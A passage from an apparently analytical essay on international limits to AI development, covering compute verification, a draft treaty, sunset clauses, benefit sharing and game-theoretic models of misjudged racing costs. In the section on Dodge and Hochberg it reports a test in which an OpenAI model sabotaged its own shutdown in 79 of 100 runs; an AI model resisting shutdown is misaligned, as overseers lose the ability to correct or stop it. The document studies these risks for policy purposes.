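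Inspections raise τ but also weaken the inspected state's position if the deal breaks down. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required because they would have revealed its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The 1922 limits on battleships avoided this dispute because spies could count ships under construction.

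### Is AI in a dead zone?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine why the conflict is worse for some technologies. They start from the fact that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to restrict the military uses without losing the civilian ones. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need access to code and internal systems to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so that access would expose a great deal.

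Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear power. An inspector in a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why states accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An inspector of AI models might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect an "IAEA for AI" to fail.

One proposal is for a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put cryptographic marks in military systems, run them on separate chips and networks, and require that auditors be able to follow the systems' reasoning. They could also make these standards a condition for buying advanced military AI. Rocketry offers a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had put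 the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the space rockets above ground, so anyone could tell them apart.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also large buyers of AI and could reserve contracts for companies that follow the rules.

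The cartel would do little about loss of control, though, because its members could label their weapons correctly and still race to superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel would work only if the first state to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage. A government that expected no such advantage would already have less reason to race.

Their objection is strongest against rules about what AI may do. A cap on the size of training runs applies to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would only need to measure how much computation took place. But such a cap also restricts valuable civilian work, and inspectors would still need access to military data centres.

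### What inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which agreements states could verify under difficult conditions. It assumes that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. Its conclusions vary greatly with the type of agreement.

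| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

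Data centres are a promising place to verify compliance because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and monitoring how known ones are used. Tracking new chips is feasible because few factories can make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Inspectors could also monitor known chips, and if doubts remained, the operator could switch the chips off.

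Finding hidden chips is harder. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only, and located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better, but satellites reliably find only data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

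Harack and colleagues describe a way to monitor known chips without exposing what they compute:

1. The data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the code and data it used without revealing them.
2. The operator later brings the real code and data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and inspected together.
3. A program there confirms that the material matches the earlier strings, then tests whether the computation followed the rules.
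4. The other country learns the result of the test but never sees the material.

If this worked, it would greatly ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Countries could also attach new hardware to the network cables, perhaps within months, although nobody knows how difficult or expensive this would be at scale. Building new checks into the chips would take years, and a rival could not fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it.

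Much of the verification is still at the design stage. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, lists research problems that need significant progress before states could verify compliance with confidence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), ordinary inspections are available now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a method that times a chip's replies to trusted servers. Because a signal takes time to travel, a fast enough reply shows that the chip is near the server without anyone having to enter the building.

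Research is the hardest thing to check, because a better training method can exist in a few people's heads. Inspectors could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and watch for experts who disappear into secret programmes. Harack and colleagues think these checks are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that publishing better verification methods could give evaders a guide.

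### Willingness may come too late

Verification gets harder as training takes less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years at the slow end of that range, or in little more than one year at the fast end. Sixteen H100s could then train it in about a week, compared with about two years now.

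Distributed training creates a similar problem, because a rule that covers only large clusters will miss developers who can combine many small ones over the internet. Governments could monitor smaller clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each measure is more intrusive and a capable adversary might still evade it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first, because small sites resemble ordinary buildings and there are far more of them.

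An agreement becomes harder to verify once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Training it might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster with only a few can run it. The owner could delete the model and still be unable to prove that no copy remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor the use of small clusters as well as training. If the model could do AI research, running it might produce algorithms that make the next one cheaper to train.

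Barnett also judges how easily governments could undo each loss. They could reverse a refusal to accept inspections, but they would find it difficult to recover chips that had spread widely, and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model. Technical obstacles are therefore permanent more often than political ones. An advance alarming enough to persuade two governments to stop could itself be irreversible.

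Even the prospect of an agreement could make this worse, because a state that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it began.

Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt, and Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risks, so all three have reasons to stress urgency. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, and their scheme is meant to withstand rapid algorithmic progress and distributed training. But it needs a few years of work, which governments must choose to fund. The outlook depends on whether governments can build the detection tools before training runs become too small for those tools to find. Governments that are not ready for a limit could still start building the tools and tracking chips, which would keep the option of a limit open at a fairly low cost.

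### What a draft treaty would require

The most detailed proposal for a halt, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, limits the number of basic arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and consent from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

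A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Countries would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

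The United States and China would initially form the executive council, and each could veto new decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the chips but could not easily sign beside China, so the researchers suggest a side arrangement like the one that already lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

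The draft would restrict research that could make the cap obsolete through better algorithms, as well as work that undermines verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, which makes interviews and monitoring more practical. They admit that under the agreement the United States would give up its lead, industry would bear costs and sensitive information could leak.

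That last risk is considerable because inspectors would see all the training code and data before a medium-sized run. They could not take storage devices away, and the facility would log their access, but they could remember what they read. Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies here much more directly than to counting chips.

The draft also limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, but satellites cannot reliably detect clusters smaller than roughly 10,000. Between those sizes, governments would depend on sales records, electricity data, informants and surprise inspections. This gap matters most at the start, because if every new chip went to a monitored site, the number of hidden chips could only fall.

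Scher and colleagues propose phasing in these measures, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions as political support grows. Nuclear verification developed in a similar way. But algorithms would keep improving during a slow start, so the measures that protect later verification, such as a register of chips, would have to come early.

### How would the limits end?

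MIRI's draft agreement would stay in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. The researchers suggest signs that this point has been reached, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), but they don't define an exact test.

That could put governments off. A state that expects great wealth from AI has to ask how long it must forgo that wealth and who decides when development resumes. Finke examined comparable treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none specifies what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. This omission matters more for a limit on AI than for a treaty against biological weapons, because everyone expects to want AI and nobody expects biological weapons to become desirable.

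Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a limit. A fixed date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it may arrive while the danger remains. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend the last months preparing to advance quickly once it ended. A panel of experts could tie the decision more closely to the danger, although governments might reject its judgement. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that the limits could be safely relaxed, because safety under the limits is a poor guide to what would happen without them, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

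He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safe development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Withdrawal would require four months' notice because the fastest builder of a frontier data centre took about that long. Members could therefore respond if an outsider started to catch up.

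An agreement with a definite end is easier to join. A government that doubts the danger risks five years of slower progress instead of an indefinite halt, and a government that is behind has less reason to fear that the agreement will keep it there permanently. But a definite end could also encourage delay, because a country that expected to win an unrestricted race could block every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire. Finke's idea of raising the cap in steps would help, because the limits would not end for everyone on a single date. It would help more if chips stayed under monitoring after the cap began to rise.

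### Sharing the benefits

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that gains from a limit can use part of what it saves to reward the other for complying. For AI, the reward could be a share in the technology. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while denying chips to countries that stay out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered peaceful nuclear technology. Sharing also narrows the gap between first and second place, so restraint becomes the better choice even when the drawbacks of racing are smaller.

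Harack and colleagues say that pooling resources in a joint institution is the easiest form of sharing to verify, because members can see from the inside what the institution does. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, through which former enemies managed industries central to their security. Handing over chips or knowledge is riskier, since the recipient may use them against the giver.

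In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that rewards tend to work best when the benefits continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. That favours access to computing in monitored data centres, which a supplier can cut off, over chips that the recipient keeps. Mueller also notes that sharing technology may make a rival both less suspicious and more capable.

Shared benefits are a stronger incentive for the country that is behind than for the one that is ahead. The United States would give away more than it received, so its main reward would have to be confidence that China had stopped too.

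### The case for refusing any agreement

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that this confidence would be an illusion. Its first argument is political. The United States and China want different world orders and can use AI to shape the outcome, so neither will accept a limit that really holds it back. Dodge and Hochberg say China supports international rules because it is behind in models and chips and would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

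They also expect the United States and China to comply differently. American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could decide that Chinese companies need not obey. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles in the 1920s and 1930s, and other countries knew but did not act. They add that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of compliance.

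Verification cannot solve this in their view, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon. Existing chip controls already leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg fear that sharing would make matters worse, as when technology and training from the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s sometimes ended up in weapons projects. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and to deny chips, tools and talent to its adversaries. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that contains the verification argument, from a conversation with one of them.)

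The objection about legal briefs and cyberattacks applies to rules on how AI is used. It does not show that inspectors couldn't count chips or measure training runs. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on controlling chips, and they think strict enforcement could preserve the West's advantage in the supply chain for up to ten years. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from China without Chinese cooperation, tracking them should be easier with that cooperation and inspectors on site. But an agreement would need more than export controls, because China would also have to account for the chips it makes itself.

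Their warning about unequal compliance is more serious. Coe and Vaynman would answer that good monitoring removes the need for trust, since each side responds to what it sees. That depends on governments being willing to respond. NIPP (2026), a paper from the institute that published Dodge and Hochberg's article, argues that Washington usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In the formula above, detecting cheating and doing nothing has the same effect as not detecting it. The MIRI draft tries to reduce this risk by gathering chips in known places, where other countries could disable them. It is uncertain whether any president would order that against a nuclear power.

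Dodge and Hochberg say least about the danger of winning the AI race. They report that an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 test runs when it wasn't explicitly told to allow shutdown, and they describe AI as starting to protect itself. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important, yet they also recommend building them as quickly as possible. That advice makes sense if a Chinese lead is more dangerous than a system nobody can control. If loss of control is the greater danger, denying chips to China would slow one developer and leave the fastest ones free to continue.

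## What happens when parties misjudge their own costs?

Governments act on what they think racing will cost them, and they can be wrong. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks, and leave differing perceptions to later work. Roussel and colleagues also give the cost of losing control a single value, though they note that states respond to the cost they perceive. If perceived costs can differ from true ones, negotiations can fail in two ways. In a deadlock, the parties keep refusing an agreement that would benefit them all. In false readiness, they seem willing to accept limits, but only because they misjudge the cost, face it only temporarily, or want something other than an agreement.

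### The two failures in numbers

In the earlier example, the first country to build AGI gets 10, the other gets 4, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of being first. With these values, a bare promise of mutual restraint can hold only if each country estimates the cost of racing at more than 1.2.

Suppose the true cost is 2. State 2 knows this, but State 1 puts the cost at 0.8. State 1 therefore believes it is in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and races whatever State 2 does. State 2 anticipates this and would get only 3.8 by holding back alone, so it races too and gets 5.0. State 1 also gets 5.0, although it expected 6.2. Both could have had 7, but State 1's mistake was enough to prevent it.

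Now suppose the true cost is 0.8, but a scare has led both states to estimate it at 2. Each expects 6.2 from racing alone and 7 from keeping an agreement, so they sign one and keep it. Some months later, State 1 corrects its estimate. It now expects 7.4 from racing alone, so it breaks the agreement and leaves State 2 with 5.0. When State 2 notices, it races as well, and both end up with 6.2.

| | Deadlock | False readiness |
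|---|---|---|
| True cost of racing | 2 | 0.8 |
| State 1's estimate | 0.8 | 2, later 0.8 |
| State 2's estimate | 2 | 2 |
| What happens | Both race | Both hold back, then State 1 races |
| True payoffs (State 1, State 2) | 5.0, 5.0 | 7.4, 5.0 |
| Payoffs if both had held back | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Both countries were right to sign in the false readiness example, since they do better with 7 than with 6.2 even at the lower cost, but they misjudged how much enforcement they needed. At a perceived cost of 2, neither country seems to gain by cheating, so negotiators have little reason to argue over penalties. At 0.8, deterring cheating takes a penalty of more than 0.4, or more than 0.8 if a cheat has only an even chance of getting caught. Frightened governments may therefore write agreements too weak to survive once they calm down.

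Enforcement could also break the deadlock, but only if State 1 thought the agreement was worth what it had to give up. An agreement that stops both countries from racing saves each of them the cost of racing, so a government will give up at most what it thinks that cost is. Suppose inspections would expose secrets worth 1 to each side. A government that puts the cost of racing at 2 will accept them, but State 1, which puts it at 0.8, will refuse, although it would have ended up with 6 instead of 5.

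A country whose own estimate is steady must also consider whether its rival's estimate will change. At a cost of 2, a state does better to hold back only if it is at least 60% confident that its rival will too. If State 2 thinks there is more than a 40% chance that State 1's alarm will fade, it does better to race from the start.

### Why a costly race can look cheap

Zartman links costly deadlocks to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People often gamble to avoid a certain loss when they would not take a similar gamble for a gain, and they are reluctant to stop once they have invested. A government that has paid for data centres and expects to lead may see a limit as a certain loss and racing as a chance to avoid it. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) list this reluctance to concede or settle among common errors that make leaders more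 aggressive and suspicious than an objective observer would be.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment in which people playing an AI race chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices earned more immediately and moved a player ahead faster, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. As the title indicates, players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. They bore the added risk themselves, whereas in a real race much of it would fall on other people, which might make recklessness more tempting.

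Overconfidence can cause deadlock even when a government judges the danger correctly. In one survey that Kahneman and Renshon cite, 94% of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, though only about a third of such businesses succeed. In an experimental war game, players who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to have overrated themselves beforehand, although the effect was statistically significant only for men. In another experiment, overconfident negotiators conceded less and reached more impasses.

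In RAND's model, suppose a government knows that racing costs 2 but expects to win an open race more than 83% of the time. It then expects more than 7 from racing, so it would refuse even a perfectly enforced limit that gave both sides an equal chance. Two rivals can both believe this at once, although their actual chances cannot total more than 100%. Kahneman and Renshon observe that wars usually begin when the two sides' estimates of victory add up to more than 100%.

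People also overrate their control over events. In one experiment, participants tried to make a particular colour appear on a screen by pressing a button, and believed they had substantial influence even though a computer determined the result. Stress makes people prefer strategies that make them feel in control, even if those strategies work less well. A government might feel safer building superintelligence itself than relying on a rival's promise, even if building it were riskier.

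These findings are suggestive, but most come from experiments that did not involve international conflict. Kahneman and Renshon admit that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision, so they offer their list as hypotheses to check against what leaders believed at the time. The biases may also vary between countries. One study found Japanese participants much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians.

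A deadlock can arise without any error. If a catastrophe would cause a country a loss of 2 but its decision-makers would bear only 40% of that, they may act as if the loss were 0.8. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society. Politicians can have a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years, so it may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. More research on the danger would not change such decisions, but making the decision-makers bear more of the loss might, for instance through legal liability.

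Fear of losing can also outweigh fear of disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that racing would promote secrecy, which would make the risks harder to debate in public. Low estimates of those risks may then go uncorrected and keep the race going.

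### When pressure hardens a party

According to ripeness theory, pain pushes parties towards talks, but Zartman acknowledges that it sometimes has the opposite effect, which he calls a resistant reaction. In the simplest case, people who meet opposition normally try harder before they consider giving up. Pressure also worsens their image of the opponent, which gives them a reason to hold out. For people he calls true believers, suffering confirms the worth of the cause, so more suffering strengthens their resolve. They relax only when the pressure eases or the other side admits fault.

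One of Zartman's examples is the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States. Washington expected pressure to bring Iran to the table. On one interpretation, Iran would not negotiate under pressure because it saw the pressure as proof that the Americans had not repented. Zartman also reports a simpler explanation, which is that until the 1980 parliamentary election, Iran gained more from holding the hostages than from releasing them. He describes Iraq's defiance before and during the 1991 Gulf War in similar terms, but notes that the United States did not want to negotiate then either. He concedes that nobody has an independent way to identify cultures that produce true believers, which makes this part of his argument hard to test.

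If one country tried to force another into an AI agreement, the pressure could make the other more determined to race. If Washington tightened chip controls to make racing too expensive for Beijing, Chinese leaders could take the shortage as proof of American hostility and treat success without American chips as a national achievement. The controls would then make winning more valuable to Beijing as well as making racing more expensive. A government has less reason to react this way to danger from the technology itself, unless it blames its rival for that danger.

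### Why parties sign limits they will not keep

Some ripe moments are brief. According to Zartman, parties that fail to act on one may lose faith in a negotiated solution or regain hope of winning. In the false readiness example, State 1 expects to gain from cheating as soon as its estimate falls from 2 to below 1.2. A government might lower its estimate that far if no accident follows the scare, researchers find a partial fix, or a new leader takes office.

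Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI has been rising since 2023. They cite an open letter from March of that year with more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

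This sequence is good evidence that concern grew, but weaker evidence that it will last. The executive order came from one administration, and in July 2025 the next one published a plan for winning the AI race. Signatures and polls also don't show how much a government would give up for a limit. A government gives up far less by sharing test results and founding institutes than by stopping a training run.

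Some parties negotiate without wanting an agreement, which Fred Iklé called negotiating for side effects in his 1964 book *How Nations Negotiate*. Zartman takes up the idea and suggests that such talks may become serious only if the parties come to see the moment as ripe. Talks about AI could help a government learn what its rival knows, reassure its voters, or delay new export controls while it catches up. It might even sign an agreement, since a government that puts the cost of racing at 0.8 can expect a payoff of 7.4 from breaking a promise that its rival keeps.

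Other leaders mean what they sign but cannot make their own side comply. Zartman reports Stedman's finding that in Rhodesia, each side's military was the most important group to convince of a stalemate. In an AI race, developers may be just as important. A president who puts the cost of racing at 2 could sign on behalf of companies that put it at 0.8, and those companies would decide how closely to follow the rules when nobody was watching. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control AGI developed by an American laboratory. They would have the same reason to doubt Washington's promise to stop that laboratory from developing AGI.

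### Misreading the other side

Two governments can judge their own costs correctly and still race when both would prefer to stop. Suppose each correctly puts its cost of racing at 2 but sees a 50% chance that the other puts its own at 0.8 and will therefore race. Each needs to be 60% confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself, and it can be at most 50% confident. Both therefore race, and each gets a payoff of 5.0.

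Rivals may gain little from telling each other what they believe. In 1995, James Fearon asked why rational states fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off. Part of his answer was that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms. Because both sides know this, they give little weight to even honest statements. A government that is frightened of AI may hide its fear so that its rival doesn't demand more in return for a limit, while one that isn't frightened may pretend to be, hoping that its rival will slow down.

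Bluffing can also backfire, as it did in the missile race of the late 1950s. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount how Khrushchev declared in October 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet leadership hoped the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe the Soviet Union was far ahead, estimating that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, but the United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

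Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American missile build-up to the mistaken belief that the country was behind. That belief explains why the build-up started better than it explains its size. The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Correcting a false estimate may not stop a race that the estimate helped to start.

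Fear of a German bomb had a similar effect during the Second World War. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some remained uneasy until after the first test. Germany never came close to building a bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the American project if he had known the Germans would fail.

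Psychological biases make rivals even harder to understand. People tend to attribute others' behavior to their character and neglect their circumstances. In an early experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and inferred the writers' real opinions, even after learning that the writers had been assigned a side. People see a rival's hostile acts as a sign of its true nature and dismiss its friendly ones as forced. Researchers found this pattern in interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. Kahneman and Renshon add that people value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary.

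A Chinese offer to pause could therefore look like weakness in Washington, just as Beijing tends to see American proposals as traps. Such suspicions are sometimes right. Kahneman and Renshon wish more politicians in the 1930s had blamed Hitler's behaviour on his character rather than the Treaty of Versailles. They argue only that leaders are suspicious more often than the evidence justifies.

Misreading is especially likely with a technology that does not exist yet. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI affects stability more than what AGI can do or how soon it will arrive. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive weapon might attack first, even if Fearon is right that AGI will not provide one. Mueller warns that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate AGI's military potential to attract investment, and that the US government has relatively little influence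 on such beliefs. Exaggeration also makes restraint harder in RAND's model. If hype convinced both governments that coming first was worth 15 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 1.2 to 2.2, and they would race even if they knew it cost them 2.

### Does more information make a race safer?

In models of technology races, whether more information helps prevent failures caused by misjudgement depends on what the parties learn and what they can do about it.

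*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race that the team with the best performance always wins. It compares races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. Armstrong and his colleagues found that when enmity between teams was high, the race was more dangerous if every team knew everyone's capability than if each knew only its own.

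Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed that assumption to allow for luck. In their model, each of two states has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. If it wins, the safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. Precautions slow a state down, so its performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

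The number *m* measures how decisive performance is in the race. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning regardless of performance. When *m* is very large, even a tiny lead settles the race.

In a very decisive race where both states' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between those capabilities divided by enmity, up to 1. Enmity measures how much a state loses when its rival wins safely, and it also runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the result when enmity is 0.9.

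| Gap in capability | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | None |

A leader that is only slightly ahead gives up nearly all its precautions, because otherwise the laggard could overtake it by giving up its own. Learning the size of the gap can therefore make a race safer, if states discover they are far apart and compete less, or more dangerous, if they discover they are close and take fewer precautions.

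Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer on average when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. In one of their simulations, this reverses when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is 6, at which point a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. If states don't know even their own capability, the race is at least as safe as when each knows only its own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

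Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of a close public race with the first satellites. President Eisenhower did not give speed a high priority in the American programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite about four months later. South Africa, in contrast, developed nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the model, so the examples do not test it.

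Knowing whether a rival has stopped may be more useful than knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and follow. If the firms learn of each other's stopping too slowly, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain in this model.

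Faster detection does not always help, though. In a second version, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms always race until disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and better monitoring can at first make an early stop harder. A firm that can soon confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait until it has done so before stopping itself, and the race continues while both wait. If detection becomes faster still, an early stop is possible again.

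In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The longer a firm can keep new capabilities to itself before deploying them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Knowing a rival's capability can still be dangerous when parties have fewer options. States in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues choose their safety level once, so if they learn that the race is close, their only possible response is to cut corners. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also use the information to respond when a rival breaks away, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from doing so.

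Transparency about capabilities is safer when the parties can use it to enforce restraint than when they are racing. Ideally, inspections would quickly confirm that a rival is keeping to its limit without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre with roughly this aim.

Better information about the danger itself can also help or hurt. It could raise both countries' payoffs from 5.0 to 7 in the deadlock example, but it breaks the agreement in the false readiness example.

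### Telling real readiness from false

Since statements are weak evidence, a government has to judge its rival's intentions by what the rival does. When a state's words and actions conflict, Mueller expects others to believe its actions. He also warns that reputations change slowly. Racing hard makes a rival harder to reassure, but restraint may not improve the rival's opinion much.

A sacrifice is informative if a party that planned to race would not make it. When Hughes opened the Washington conference in 1921, he named American ships to scrap as well as British and Japanese ones. A government could do something similar with AI by halting a valuable training run or moving its chips to monitored sites before its rival did. Cancelling a project that was already failing would show much less. Mueller mentions a more extreme option, in which the United States would deliberately leave its AI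 infrastructure vulnerable to attack. He thinks this would be hard to arrange because private companies own most of that infrastructure and much of it has backups.

Abraham and colleagues note that verification lets countries show credibly that they are cooperating. Accepting inspection can also indicate how much a government thinks racing would cost, because it will not give up more than that for an enforced limit. If it accepts inspections that expose secrets worth 1.5, it presumably puts the cost of racing above 1.5, which is over the threshold of 1.2. This inference does not hold if the government mainly wants to see what its own inspectors can learn. A refusal is weaker evidence, since Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had nothing to hide.

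Sacrifices and inspections help to expose a bluff, but they do not show whether a leader can carry out an agreement. Support from hardliners is better evidence of that. Zartman describes how hawks within each party, who are impervious to the pain of a conflict, come to perceive it. If generals, developers and politicians known for wanting to beat the rival all defend a limit, a later leader will find it harder to abandon. Their reasons matter, though, since some may support a limit only because they expect it to hold back the other side.

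False readiness is hardest to detect when it comes from a passing scare, because frightened leaders mean what they say. They may make real sacrifices and win over hardliners who are just as frightened. The best evidence that they have changed their minds is that they still want a limit after the fear has faded. Khrushchev accepted a partial test ban more than six months after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that he was not acting out of panic. The same test will apply to the American and Chinese talks of 2026.

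But waiting to see whether fear lasts is risky with AI, because limits become harder to verify as chips spread and training gets cheaper. Governments could instead sign while they are alarmed and include penalties strong enough to deter cheating after the alarm fades. In the false readiness example, State 1's expected penalty for cheating would have to exceed 0.4, and both countries would have to agree to this when neither thought it necessary.

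## Must agreement wait for a disaster?

Governments are more likely to accept strict terms while they are frightened. Some analysts doubt that anything short of a serious crisis will frighten Washington and Beijing enough. But a first disaster could do irreversible harm, or convince one side that the other had attacked it.

### The argument that a crisis has to come first

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that better proposals cannot end the deadlock because the main parties have little interest in ending it. The US government can regulate its own companies without a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that reach confidential model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Other governments fear losing access to the technology. Rapid progress may therefore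 become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore.

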